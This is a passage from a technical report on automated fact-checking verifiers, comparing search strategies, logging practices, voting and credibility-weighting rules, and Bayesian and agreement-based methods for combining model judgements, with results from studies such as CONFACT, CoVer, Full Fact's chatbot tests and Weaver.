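Repeating the single search gave the same accuracy as the tool agent on both Wikipedia datasets. On AVeriTeC, the agent was six points ahead of the first single-search run, but with 100 claims this could be chance. The agent also delivered complete evidence to the judge less often. On FEVER, for instance, it did so for 43 of 66 claims, compared with 54 for the single search. It found complete evidence for 48 claims but left some of it out of the final packet. Many of its investigations ended because it reached the step limit or repeated an action.

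The researchers then compared the agent with a single search on 714 Wikipedia claims that they hadn't used before. The agent was right on 54.2% of them and the single search on 55.7%, and the agent used almost nine model calls per claim. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from the agent being 5.2 points worse to 2.1 points better, so a large benefit from the agent on such claims is unlikely.

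The gate did slightly better in another run, in which the server loaded the model only once and identical requests rarely got different verdicts. It corrected seven verdicts and made one correct verdict wrong, using more than twice as many model calls as a single search. Even this gain is far smaller than the loss from moving to the full collections.

Extra searches have helped more in other settings. *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions* (McCleary and Ghawaly, 2026) tested six models on questions that often require facts from several documents. Accuracy generally rose up to about three searches and then levelled off. On HotpotQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 70.2% of questions correctly with one search, 86.1% with two and 86.7% with three, though it reached 92.9% with no limit. In these questions, one search often supplies the name needed for the next. Usmanova and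 colleagues also found that an agent that searched repeatedly was more accurate on AVeriTeC than one limited to a single search, but it remained far less accurate than a model given the reference evidence.

Extra searches are therefore most likely to help when the first packet lacks a specific fact that a new query could find. They can do harm when no answer exists. When Xie and colleagues raised o4-mini's search limit from 0 to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven searches, but it correctly abstained less and less often.

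### Failures that are not abstentions

Each added step is another place the program can fail. Pavlíček and colleagues recorded an operational failure when a reply broke the required format or a procedure didn't finish within its limits. They counted these cases as errors, never as abstentions. An abstention is a judgement that the evidence doesn't settle the claim, and a program that fails in these ways hasn't judged the evidence.

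In the small stores, 262 of 4,688 runs failed, not counting the tool agent's. The dependency controller accounted for 154 of these failures, and invalid replies from the judge accounted for 98. The controller also lowered accuracy by 14 to 23 points compared with a single search. Part of that loss comes from the scoring, which ignored the verdict the judge returned in all 154 cases. A larger model might follow the required format more reliably, but the researchers tested the search procedures only with the 9-billion-parameter model.

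In the test with 714 new claims, about 5% of runs failed because the judge reached its length limit while still reasoning about its verdict. If the program had accepted the verdict at the start of each of these replies, the single search would have gained 14 correct labels. A verifier that recorded these failures as "not enough information" would hide a problem that a longer limit or a simpler reply format might fix.

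### How far the results apply

The exact percentages probably won't carry over to other verifiers. Most come from one small model and about 100 claims per dataset, and AVeriTeC's two rare labels cover only 13 claims. The researchers also used all 293 claims while developing the system, which may have affected both its accuracy and the comparisons between its parts. The 714 new claims address this concern only for the single search and the tool agent on Wikipedia.

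The counts of overturned verdicts are more reliable because they come directly from saved replies. But they cover only one set of rules, and the ten-judge test shows how much a rule's effect depends on the model.

### What to log

A builder can locate many errors by saving what passes between the stages.

| Record | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Contents and version of the collection | The evidence was never available |
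| Candidates returned by each search | The search missed the evidence |
| Packet, in the order the judge read it | Selection dropped a passage, or a new order changed the verdict |
| Full request to the judge and its full reply | The verdict contradicts the reasoning, or identical requests get different verdicts |
| Verdict before validation, and any rule that changed it | A rule removed a correct verdict |
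| Operational failures, with the component responsible | A crash or invalid reply looks like an abstention |

For the Labor Day claim, this log would show that the packet contained the right sentence, the stance was "refutes", the first verdict was "supported", and the stance rule changed that verdict. The builder would know to fix the judge's reply format or the rule, not the search.

The first three records are most useful when the builder knows the right evidence, which isn't the case for a new claim. Pavlíček and colleagues therefore suggest keeping a fixed set of test claims and rerunning it after every update to the collection. The reference evidence should identify the passage as well as the page, since a verifier can retrieve the right page and still miss the relevant passage.

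Logs are less conclusive when a verifier searches in several steps, because an early error changes every later query. In *When Failures Propagate* (2026), Pothuru, Setty and Vidra altered the evidence at a known step of three-step questions and let Claude Haiku 4.5 continue from there. They tried to identify the altered step in runs that ended in a wrong answer. When the fault was in the second or third step, a model that read the record found it in at most 48% of cases, even though it had the correct answer. Repairing one step at a time and asking for a new answer did no better on these faults.

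## Votes, credibility weights and default answers

Even when the packet contains the right passages, some may contradict others, and the verifier needs a way to choose between them. Many verifiers use a fixed rule that counts the results, ranks them or adds up their weights. Such rules take little compute and are easy to inspect, but each has its own typical error. A rule also needs a default answer for ties and missing evidence, and in at least one system the default affects accuracy more than the weights do.

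### Four rules and their error rates

The three hypothetical tools from the earlier example show how the rules differ. A and B return "supports" for 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and C for 95% and 5%. If their errors are independent, three of the rules have these error rates:

| Rule | Verdict if A and B support and C refutes | True claims called false | False claims called true |
|---|---|---|---|
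| Majority vote | Supported | 1.9% | 5.6% |
| Any refutation wins | Refuted | 23.1% | 0.2% |
| Priority order, with C first | Refuted | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The "any refutation wins" rule almost never approves a false claim, because all three tools would have to be wrong at once (20% × 20% × 5% = 0.2%), but it rejects nearly a quarter of true claims. It suits a verifier for which approving a false claim is much worse than rejecting a true one.

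The fourth rule, a weighted sum, gives each tool a weight and compares the totals on the two sides. With these three tools it adds little. If C outweighs A and B together, C decides every case, as in the priority order. If no tool outweighs the other two combined, any two that agree win, as in a majority vote. Weighted sums are more useful when there are many results or when each result gets its own weight. The weights can come from measured error rates or, as in the systems described below, from judgements about sources and passages.

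A majority vote loses its advantage when tools make the same errors. If A and B always read the same web page and return the same result, they outvote C whenever it disagrees. The majority is then wrong on 10% of true claims and 20% of false ones, which is worse than using C alone. Voting also raises the error rate if most sources are unreliable. With three independent sources that are each wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 64.8% of the time.

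A verifier that ranks its tools by priority uses the first answer it gets and ignores the lower-ranked tools, so they can't correct a silent failure in a higher-ranked one. If it ranks a statistics database first and the database returns figures for the wrong year, the verifier uses those figures even when ten news reports have the right one.

### Claims with several parts

Under an "any refutation wins" rule, the more finely a model splits a true claim, the more likely the verifier is to call it false. The rule seems natural because a claim that joins several statements is false if any one of them is false. But suppose a true claim has five parts and the verifier wrongly refutes each part 5% of the time, independently of the others. All five pass with a probability of 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, so the verifier calls the whole claim false about 23% of the time. With ten parts, the figure is 40%.

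Accepting a claim when most of its parts pass avoids these errors but fails to reject almost every claim with a single false part. The next table assumes that the verifier refutes a false part 80% of the time and that its errors are independent.

| Rule for five parts | True claims called false | Claims with one false part caught |
|---|---|---|
| All parts must pass | 22.6% | 83.7% |
| Most parts must pass | 0.1% | 1.1% |
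| All must pass, but the verifier rejects a part only after two refutations | 1.2% | 64.4% |

A second check is a good compromise only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Another search of the same index may return the same misleading page.

None of these rules gives more weight to the parts that matter most. Zhang and colleagues found that their verifier, CoVer, sometimes accepted a whole post because evidence supported the event it mentioned, even though nothing supported the implied cause. In a pilot test, they added a third label, "partially supported", for posts with both supported and unsupported parts. CoVer chose the correct label in 80.6% of cases.

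### Conflicting web pages

*Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset called CONFACT to test how voting works on real search results. The researchers started with 3,180 claims clearly labelled true or false, 566 from AVeriTeC and 2,614 from FactCheckQA. GPT-4 turned each claim into a yes-or-no question, and the researchers saved the first ten pages that Google returned for it.

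GPT-4 then judged each page's stance three times: from the web address alone, from the text, and from the text after writing out its reasoning. The majority judgement became the page's stance, so the dataset itself depends on a vote. GPT-4 found pages on both sides of 611 claims (19.2%). Human annotators reviewed pairs of opposing pages and confirmed conflicting evidence for 287 claims, or 9% of the original set. A typical example is the claim that the footballer Paul Pogba quit France's national team over President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. The search returned opposing reports from the BBC and from Mehr News Agency, an outlet that a media-rating site considers untrustworthy.

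The correct answer is "no" for 236 of the 287 claims, so a program that always answered "no" would be right 82.2% of the time. Ge and colleagues therefore also report macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the two answers and is low for a program that never gives the rarer one.

Three small open models were given the five most relevant passages for each claim. For the majority vote, the model answered the question separately for each passage, and the most common answer became the verdict. Accuracy was 82.9% with all three models, but macro-F1 was only 49.1. These scores imply that the vote answered "yes" for only two of the 51 true claims.

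Ge and colleagues explain that a vote favours whichever position appears most often, which amplifies misinformation when poor sources outnumber good ones. They found that even without a formal vote, the model often sided with three low-credibility sources that agreed over one authoritative source that contradicted them. Votes may also go wrong when a model must answer "yes" or "no" for every passage. It may choose "no" when a passage doesn't address the question, and a few such passages could outvote one that confirms the claim.

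### Where source credibility can enter

A verifier can use source credibility at three stages. It can discard pages from poor sources before selecting passages, rank passages partly by credibility, or show the judge a description of each source next to its passage. Ge and colleagues tried all three with ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. The figures below are accuracy and macro-F1, in percent, for the 287 claims.

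| Use of credibility | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, direct answer | 70.0 / 63.8 | 77.7 / 67.8 | 76.0 / 67.9 |
| None, reasoning before the answer | 76.0 / 65.5 | 72.5 / 64.3 | 73.9 / 68.0 |
| None, majority vote | 82.9 / 49.1 | 82.9 / 49.1 | 82.9 / 49.1 |
| Discard poor sources | 69.3 / 63.0 | 77.7 / 67.8 | 76.3 / 68.2 |
| Rank by relevance and credibility | 67.3 / 60.5 | 73.9 / 61.7 | 73.5 / 64.1 |
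| Describe sources, direct answer | 72.8 / 66.5 | 78.4 / 68.1 | 78.4 / 69.8 |
| Describe sources, reasoning before the answer | 78.4 / 66.1 | 72.5 / 67.8 | 77.0 / 72.4 |
| Always answer "no" | 82.2 / 45.1 | 82.2 / 45.1 | 82.2 / 45.1 |

Describing the sources to the judge worked best, but the benefit was small. With the same style of answer, the descriptions raised accuracy by 0 to 3.1 points, or at most nine claims. Yang and colleagues similarly found that naming a source such as Reuters or Reddit hardly changed how often models adopted a wrong search result.

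All three models were less accurate with credibility ranking than when they answered directly without it. The formula adds 0.8 times a passage's credibility score to its relevance score. If both scores run from 0 to 1, a passage with a relevance of 0.5 from a source rated 0.9 gets 1.22, while one with a relevance of 0.9 from a source rated 0.2 gets 1.06. The judge may then receive a reputable article that contains little about the claim. Discarding poor sources can also remove contrasting evidence that would help a judge recognise misinformation.

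Adding passages didn't help either. When Ge and colleagues raised the number from five to ten, Llama's accuracy fell from 72.8% to 71.8% in the setting where it saw source descriptions and answered directly.

All of this assumes that the ratings are right, and people are not good at rating sources. The annotators rated 95.8% of mainstream news sources as neutral or better, but Media Bias/Fact Check rated about 30% of them unreliable. The annotators trusted about 70% of the sources the site had flagged. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the site may be biased too. A single rating also can't reflect that an outlet may cover some subjects better than others.

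Ratings from a language model were no better. For sources missing from the site, the researchers had a model write descriptions based on web searches. Using these descriptions to discard poor sources cut Llama's accuracy from 70.0% to 64.5%. In one case, a generated description called the blog Tax Research UK highly reliable, and the model followed it and gave a wrong answer about the British deficit, despite contrary evidence from Full Fact.

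Four language-technology researchers did little better than guess on a sample of 20 claims. They were right 49.5% of the time without source descriptions and 50.3% of the time with the site's ratings, partly because they often answered "unsure". The sample is too small to show whether the ratings helped, but it suggests that these conflicts are hard for people too.

### How CoVer weighs evidence

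CoVer rates each piece of evidence instead of each outlet. Zhang and colleagues developed it for posts on X, where contributors to the Community Notes program can attach corrections to a post or argue that it needs none. Other contributors then rate these notes as helpful or unhelpful.

For each note or other piece of evidence, a language model decides whether it supports the claim, refutes it or is irrelevant. The model also gives four scores between 0 and 1:

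- Directness measures whether the item addresses the central point of the claim.
- Alignment measures whether it concerns the same people, time, place and numbers.
- Reliability reflects the source and, for notes, the ratings from other contributors.
- Informativeness is low for headlines and repeated rumours.

The item's quality is the average of the four. CoVer adds up the quality of the supporting items and, separately, of the refuting items. It drops the side with the smaller sum, along with any item below a minimum quality, and asks the model whether the remaining evidence establishes the claim. If the answer is yes, a last check rejects support that merely quotes a rumour or is about something else.

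Adding up quality does not fully solve the problem of numbers. Suppose two viral headlines support the post about vaccines and excess deaths, each with a quality of 0.5, and a statement from the journal refutes it with a quality of 0.9:

supports: 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0

refutes: 0.9

The headlines outweigh the journal's statement, so CoVer drops the statement. If the minimum quality is 0.6, CoVer then discards the headlines as too weak and has no evidence left. The model would presumably answer "insufficient", which CoVer converts to refuted. The post gets the right label, but only because of this default.

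If a true post has one excellent supporting source (0.9) and two weak refuting notes (0.5 each), the refuting side wins. CoVer doesn't recheck the supporting source, because its last check applies only to supported verdicts.

CoVer resolves every unclear case in the same direction, although the four labels used in AVeriTeC would allow finer distinctions:

| Situation | CoVer's label | Label in a four-label scheme |
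|---|---|---|
| Both sums are equal and above zero | Refuted | Conflicting evidence |
| All items are irrelevant, so both sums are zero | Refuted | Not enough information |
| The remaining evidence is insufficient | Refuted | Not enough information |
| The supporting evidence fails the last check | Refuted | Usually not enough information |

Zhang and colleagues defend the tie rule as a cautious way to avoid approving claims without support. They also argue that neither insufficient nor contradictory evidence would count as support under their labelling scheme. But "refuted" is a decisive verdict that can be wrong, and they acknowledge that labelling a true claim refuted can suppress accurate information.

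### High accuracy on mostly false posts

The main test used ContraNote, a dataset of 33,686 posts whose notes disagreed. A post counts as refuted if at least one note calling it misleading was rated helpful. It counts as supported if raters rejected all such notes and most of the post's notes defended it. By this standard, 27,445 posts (81.5%) are refuted.

CoVer's accuracy was 86.0%, only 4.5 points higher than a program that labels every post refuted. It labelled 97.6% of refuted posts correctly but only 31.4% of supported ones, so its balanced accuracy was 64.5%, compared with 50% for that program.

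These percentages would fit a sample of 200 posts in which CoVer correctly labelled 161 of 165 refuted posts and 11 of 35 supported ones. A sample that small would explain why CoVer's lead over Confact, the source-aware method of Ge and colleagues, was not statistically significant. Confact's accuracy was lower (82.8%), but its balanced accuracy was much higher (76.1%) because it recognised 65.7% of the supported posts.

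A tie-breaking rule can easily raise accuracy on such data. In another comparison, Zhang and colleagues gave Confact and three older verifiers about five model calls per post, the same number CoVer makes. They combined each method's answers by majority vote and counted ties as refuted.

| Method | Standard run: accuracy / balanced accuracy | Several calls and a vote: accuracy / balanced accuracy |
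|---|---|---|
| FacTool | 71.1% / 71.2% | 84.0% / 65.1% |
| FactCheckGPT | 72.2% / 62.9% | 83.0% / 61.4% |
| FIRE | 72.2% / 68.5% | 85.5% / 63.9% |
| Confact | 82.8% / 76.1% | 85.5% / 66.0% |

All four methods became more accurate and less balanced, and their scores moved close to CoVer's. The test can't separate the effect of the vote from that of the tie rule, but the extra accuracy came with more errors on supported posts.

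Removing the step in CoVer that weighs the two sides lowered accuracy to 69.0% and balanced accuracy to 49.7%. Giving the model the notes as plain text, without structured fields such as their stance and ratings, lowered accuracy by only two points and raised balanced accuracy to 71.2%. Removing the last check hardly changed either figure.

CoVer did better on other data. In a second ContraNote task, it had to pick the note that raters had found helpful, and the two possible answers were equally common. Its accuracy was 88.5% and its balanced accuracy 89.2%, compared with an accuracy of 64.5% for the best of the five main competitors. On this task, removing the last check lowered CoVer's accuracy to 68.5%. On the 287 CONFACT claims, CoVer was right 88.4% of the time, six points more than always answering "no" would achieve, and it recognised 52.9% of the true claims. It used GPT-4o, a more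 capable model than the three small ones in the original CONFACT tests.

The default verdict for ties mattered more than the weights. When Zhang and colleagues varied the weights of the four quality scores, macro-F1 changed by at most 1.3 points. Counting ties as supported instead of refuted improved performance on the 287 CONFACT claims by 4.19 points, even though most of those claims are false, but lowered it by 2.15 points on the task of picking notes.

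When three trained annotators judged 500 ContraNote posts, their majority agreed with the dataset's label in 94.2% of cases. But a third of the disagreements examined by hand were about whether the post needed a note at all, for example because it was satire. A "Supported" label can therefore simply mean that raters saw no need for a correction.

### Missing evidence read as falsehood

Treating missing evidence as a refutation makes sense when the source is complete. If an official list of a parliament's members doesn't contain a name, the person is not a member. Web searches aren't guaranteed to be complete, so the value of an empty result depends on the share of true claims for which the search finds support. Similarly, the value of an empty result from a watermark detector depends on the share of watermarks it can find.

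If a search finds support for 90% of true claims about well-covered subjects and 5% of false ones, finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of 10% / 95%, or about 0.11. This lowers the probability that a claim is true from 50% to about 10%. For obscure or very recent events, the search might find support for only 30% of true claims. The ratio is then 70% / 95%, or about 0.74, and the probability falls only to 42%. A verifier that answers "refuted" whenever the search finds nothing would therefore be wrong about 10% of the time in the first case and 42% in the second.

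If the verifier hasn't searched at all, the lack of evidence means even less. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), a *Columbia Journalism Review* article, describes such a case. In January 2026, hours after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, a search chatbot, also denied the capture and suggested that such reports probably came from misinformation.

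Wired blamed the models' training cutoff. But when researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, two days after the attack, it searched the web and answered correctly. They concluded that ChatGPT was inconsistent about when to search. More coverage was available by then, so the tests weren't identical, but Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot had not made the mistake. Perplexity told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and spent less computing power on it.

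A verifier can prevent this error by recording whether a search took place and refusing to issue a decisive verdict on a recent event without one. Memory is unreliable even for older claims. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that models relying on memory alone had macro-F1 scores of only about 0.1 to 0.3 out of 1. Chatbots can also keep giving stale information for longer than a few days. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and found that they sometimes failed to recognise that a policy or figure had changed.

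### Chatbots before and after a fact-check

Missing evidence can also lead a program to accept a false claim. In February 2026, Full Fact began asking Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models neutrally worded questions just before it published a fact-check, and again afterwards. In August it reported 39 major errors from the first five months, most of which involved accepting something false. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model described a fake picture of a broken Ryanair cabin window as real.

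Only a few errors went the other way. Gemini 3.1 Pro said genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated, and Grok denied that the party Reform UK had said it would keep free prescriptions in Wales. The claims Full Fact investigates often turn out to be false, so the test gave the chatbots fewer chances to deny something true, and the imbalance doesn't show that they accept claims by default. Full Fact also reported the number of errors but not the number of questions, so there is no error rate to compare.

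Many answers improved once a fact-check was online. All the chatbots that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected their answers, and others cited Full Fact's articles when they changed theirs. But two Gemini models still described a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real, and Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated its error about the market fire. Grok withdrew a false quotation it had attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then wrongly denied that he was the mayor.

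When a chatbot answers correctly after a fact-check is published, it may only have found the fact-check. Benchmarks built from old claims have the same weakness if a verifier can find the published verdict, because new claims don't have one yet.

Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel. When Google retested the claims on the Gemini website, the chatbot "consistently debunked" them. But Google ran its test after Full Fact contacted it, when the fact-checks were already available, so the result doesn't show how the website would have answered beforehand. OpenAI also objected to the developer channel, and said that giving ChatGPT links to posts instead of the original images or videos had affected the results.

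Developers can also change how often a chatbot declines to answer. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading AI tools repeated false claims in 35% of their answers about topics in the news in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, developers had made chatbots decline fewer questions and given them web access, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). Both changes happened between the two audits, so the figures can't show how much of the increase came from answering questions the chatbots would previously have declined.

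## Combining tools according to their error rates

Hand-set credibility weights are guesses about how much each piece of evidence should count. A builder who has measured how often each tool is wrong on true and on false claims can instead use Bayes' theorem to calculate the weights and the probability that a claim is true. This calculation relies on the tools' errors being independent, but they often aren't when tools share a model, a search index or an article.

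### Multiplying the likelihood ratios

To combine several results, Bayes' theorem compares how probable the whole set of results is if the claim is true and if it is false. When the tools err independently, each of these probabilities is the product of the tools' separate probabilities. The likelihood ratios therefore multiply:

odds after = odds before × ratio of tool 1 × ratio of tool 2 × …

In the running example, the "supports" results from tools A and B each have a ratio of 4.5. Tool C returns "refutes" for 5% of true claims and 95% of false ones, a ratio of 1/19. If the claim was equally likely to be true or false at the start, the odds become

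1 × 4.5 × 4.5 × 1/19 = 1.07

or a probability of 52%. The evidence hardly favours either of the opposite verdicts that a majority vote and a priority order would give.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, in which A and B add 1.50 each and C subtracts 2.94. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) notes that this kind of weighted vote is the best possible rule when the voters err independently and the weights are accurate. A tool's weight can depend on its answer. If A had refuted the claim, it would have subtracted 2.08 rather than 1.50, because A wrongly refutes true claims less often than it wrongly supports false ones.

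With these three tools and even starting odds, the rule always gives the same verdict as a majority vote. It also gives a probability, so it distinguishes cases that a vote treats alike. The probability that a claim is true is 99.7% when all three tools support it, 91% when C and one of the others support it, and only 52% when A and B support it against C.

The probability also depends on the starting odds and on what happened to each tool. The last column below takes its starting odds from AVeriTeC's test set, where 29% of decisive claims are supported.

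| Situation | Combined ratio | Probability, starting from 50% | Probability, starting from 29% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B support independently, C refutes | 1.07 | 52% | 30% |
| A and B read the same page, C refutes | 0.24 | 19% | 9% |
| A and B support independently, C times out | 20.25 | 95% | 89% |
| A and B read the same page, C times out | 4.5 | 82% | 65% |

If tools A and B read the same page and respond to it the same way, the second result adds nothing, so the verifier should count the two results as one. If it counts them separately, it will treat a claim that is probably false as undecided.

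If C times out, a claim that would have been undecided looks 95% certain instead. That figure is correct for the remaining evidence if timeouts are equally common for true and false claims. But if sites tend to take down false stories, a missing page is weak evidence against the claim and needs its own likelihood ratio. In both cases, the verifier should report that C, its most accurate tool, returned no result.

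The error rates are uncertain. Suppose a builder tested C on 100 true claims and C wrongly refuted five. The 95% confidence interval for that error rate runs from about 2% to 11%. Over this range, the answer in the first row of the table moves from 31% to 70%, even if every other rate is exact.

The error rates also predict how often each pattern of results should occur, so a builder can check the rates without knowing which claims are true. A and B should return "supports" while C returns "refutes" for about 4% of claims, whether the claims are true or false. If this happens for 15% of claims, at least one error rate is wrong or the tools don't err independently.

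### What independence requires

Good tools often agree because their results all depend on whether the claim is true. The multiplication rule requires only conditional independence, which means that the tools' errors are unrelated among false claims and, separately, among true claims. For false claims, B must wrongly return "supports" 20% of the time whether or not A has made the same mistake.

Two search tools that use the same index break this condition when the same misleading page ranks first for both. Separate indexes don't always help, since ten news sites may have copied the same mistaken agency report. Two judges built on the same language model can misread a passage in the same way. Some claims are also harder than others, so when one tool gets a claim wrong, the next is more likely to get it wrong too.

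### Shared errors between language models

Models from different companies share many errors too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did pairs of more accurate models from different companies.

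*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed questions about Colombian law picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, the best single model was right on 90.5%, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

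A correlation can be converted into an effective number of voters. If *k* voters have an average error correlation of *r*, their votes carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent votes. With a correlation of 0.39, nine voters are worth about 2.2, and no number of additional voters with the same correlation could bring the total above 2.6.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports results for a panel of nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to judging whether a passage supports a claim. The correct label was the majority answer of 100 people. The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items and its best member on 71.8%, whereas nine independent judges with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were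 wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some shared errors may reflect doubtful labels. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Choosing the best model from each family didn't help either, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different families.

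*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports the same pattern in newer models. Its main panel consisted of five small open models with two prompts each. When choosing the better of two responses, these ten judges had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

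Correlations of this size would change the verdict in the running example. If the errors of A and B had a correlation of 0.21 among both true and false claims, their agreement would have a ratio of 11.3 instead of 20.25. The probability that the claim is true, given all three results including C's refutation, would then be 37% instead of 52%. At a correlation of 0.56, that probability would be 26%.

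These studies compared models that answered the same questions. Tools that use different sources, such as a statistics database and a reverse-image search, may share fewer errors. But if one language model writes the queries for both tools and interprets their results, it can introduce the same mistake into each.

### Adjusting for dependence

The simplest adjustment is to group results by origin and count each group once, which requires the verifier to record the page, index and model behind each result. Grouping is too strict when tools share a source but don't always make the same mistake. A builder with enough labelled claims can then measure the tools' joint rates instead, without assuming that the tools are independent. If A and B jointly support 86% of true claims and 12% of false ones, their joint support is about 7 times as likely for a true claim as for a false one.

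The number of possible patterns doubles with each added tool, so ten tools already have 1,024. Balasubramanian and colleagues reduce the problem by modelling only pairs. In their Ising model, a type of model that physicists first used for magnets, the log-odds of the claim are

constant + a weight for each vote + a weight for each pair of votes

The pair weights let the program discount agreement between judges who tend to err together. If each pair is linked in the same way for true and false items, the pair weights cancel and a plain weighted vote is again the best rule, though with different weights.

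Adding judges doesn't necessarily remove the errors that come from ignoring dependence between them. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove this with a constructed case in which every judge is better than chance, but occasionally most of them switch to the wrong answer together. A rule that assumes the judges are independent counts their agreement as decisive, so its error rate never falls to zero, however many judges vote. A rule that accounts for the dependence becomes almost perfect as judges are added. In tests with six language models on relevance, toxicity and summary quality, the researchers' method also did better than the classical methods.

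In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) instead model shared influences on judges' scores, such as a preference for long answers. Their method separates the scores into a component for true quality and components for these influences, and can do so without labelled answers. On 12 benchmarks, this reduced errors by up to 26.8%. One version assumes that the strongest pattern shared by the judges reflects quality. In fact-checking, this assumption could fail when most of the tools have read the same wrong article. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when the assumption is doubtful.

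Other attempts gained little. Hossain and colleagues tested two methods of ranking decisions by how much independent support they had. On eight factuality datasets, neither method was more precise than ranking by plain majority. In Kohli's tests, a panel of judges lost accuracy through shared errors. Weighting the judges by their accuracy, or by error rates estimated from their agreement, recovered at most 11% of that loss.

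Adding a different kind of tool may therefore help more than using a better formula, as long as the tool is accurate enough. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. The panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 still did better, at 93.3%, even though its members' errors were highly correlated.

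### Error rates without known answers

The most direct way to measure error rates is to run each tool on claims with known answers. If such claims are scarce, the tools' agreement with one another can substitute for some of the known answers.

In a simple case, each tool is equally accurate on true and false claims, and the tools' errors are independent. If A and B are right 85% of the time and C is right 95% of the time, A and B will agree on 74.5% of claims, and each will agree with C on 81.5%. A builder can measure these agreement rates without knowing which claims are true.

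To work backwards, define a tool's *edge* as twice its accuracy minus one, so that guessing has an edge of 0 and perfection an edge of 1. For two independent tools, twice their agreement rate minus one equals the product of their edges. The observed rates give 0.49 for A and B, and 0.63 for each of them with C. Therefore

(edge of C)² = 0.63 × 0.63 / 0.49 = 0.81

C's edge is 0.9, which corresponds to an accuracy of 95%. The same calculation gives 85% for A and B.

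The square root could also be negative. Tools that are right 15%, 15% and 5% of the time would agree as often as these three, so agreement rates alone can't show whether a set of tools is usually right or usually wrong. The builder has to either assume most of the tools are better than chance or test them on a few labelled claims.

Dependent errors cause a worse problem. Suppose A and B always read the same page and return the same result, but are right only 85% of the time. Because they always agree, the formula estimates their accuracy at 100%. It also puts C, the best tool, at 81.5% instead of 95%. An unsupervised method can therefore give the most weight to tools that duplicate each other.

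Dawid and Skene published the classic method of this kind in 1979 to estimate the error rates of clinicians who had assessed the same patients. Applied to tools, it starts with a provisional answer for every claim, such as the majority vote. It then estimates each tool's error rates as if these answers were correct, and uses those rates to calculate a new probability that each claim is true. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing. The method allows different error rates for true and false claims, but it assumes conditional independence. On one of Kohli's datasets, it was 70.7% accurate, slightly below the 72.0% of a majority vote.

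Data programming, which Ratner and colleagues introduced in 2016, applies the same idea to producing training data. Experts write many short rules, each of which labels some examples and abstains on the rest. A statistical model estimates each rule's accuracy from the pattern of votes, then combines the votes into one probabilistic label per example.

### Weaver

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) adapted these methods to language models that check answers. In the main test, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each exam or mathematics question, and the paper's program, Weaver, had to pick a correct one. Weaver combined scores from 33 models, some language-model judges and others reward models, which are trained to score responses.

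Weaver first converts every score into a vote to accept or reject the answer. It then calculates

P(correct | votes) = P(correct) × P(vote 1 | correct) × … × P(vote 33 | correct) / P(votes)

This is the same rule as in the running example, written with probabilities instead of odds. The overall share of correct answers, P(correct), comes from a labelled sample of about 1% of the questions, sometimes as few as five to ten questions.

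Weaver estimates the models' error rates from how often they agree. For any assumed error rates, it can calculate how often two models should both accept an answer. For example, if half of all claims are true, and tools A and B each support 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, both should return "supports" for 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 42.5% of claims. Weaver adjusts the assumed error rates until its predictions for all pairs, and for each model alone, match the observed votes as closely as possible.

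| Way of choosing an answer | Average accuracy on four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Take the first answer | 68.4% |
| Take the most common of 100 answers | 72.2% |
| Plain average of ten highly ranked reward models | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Always find a correct answer if there is one | 91.9% |

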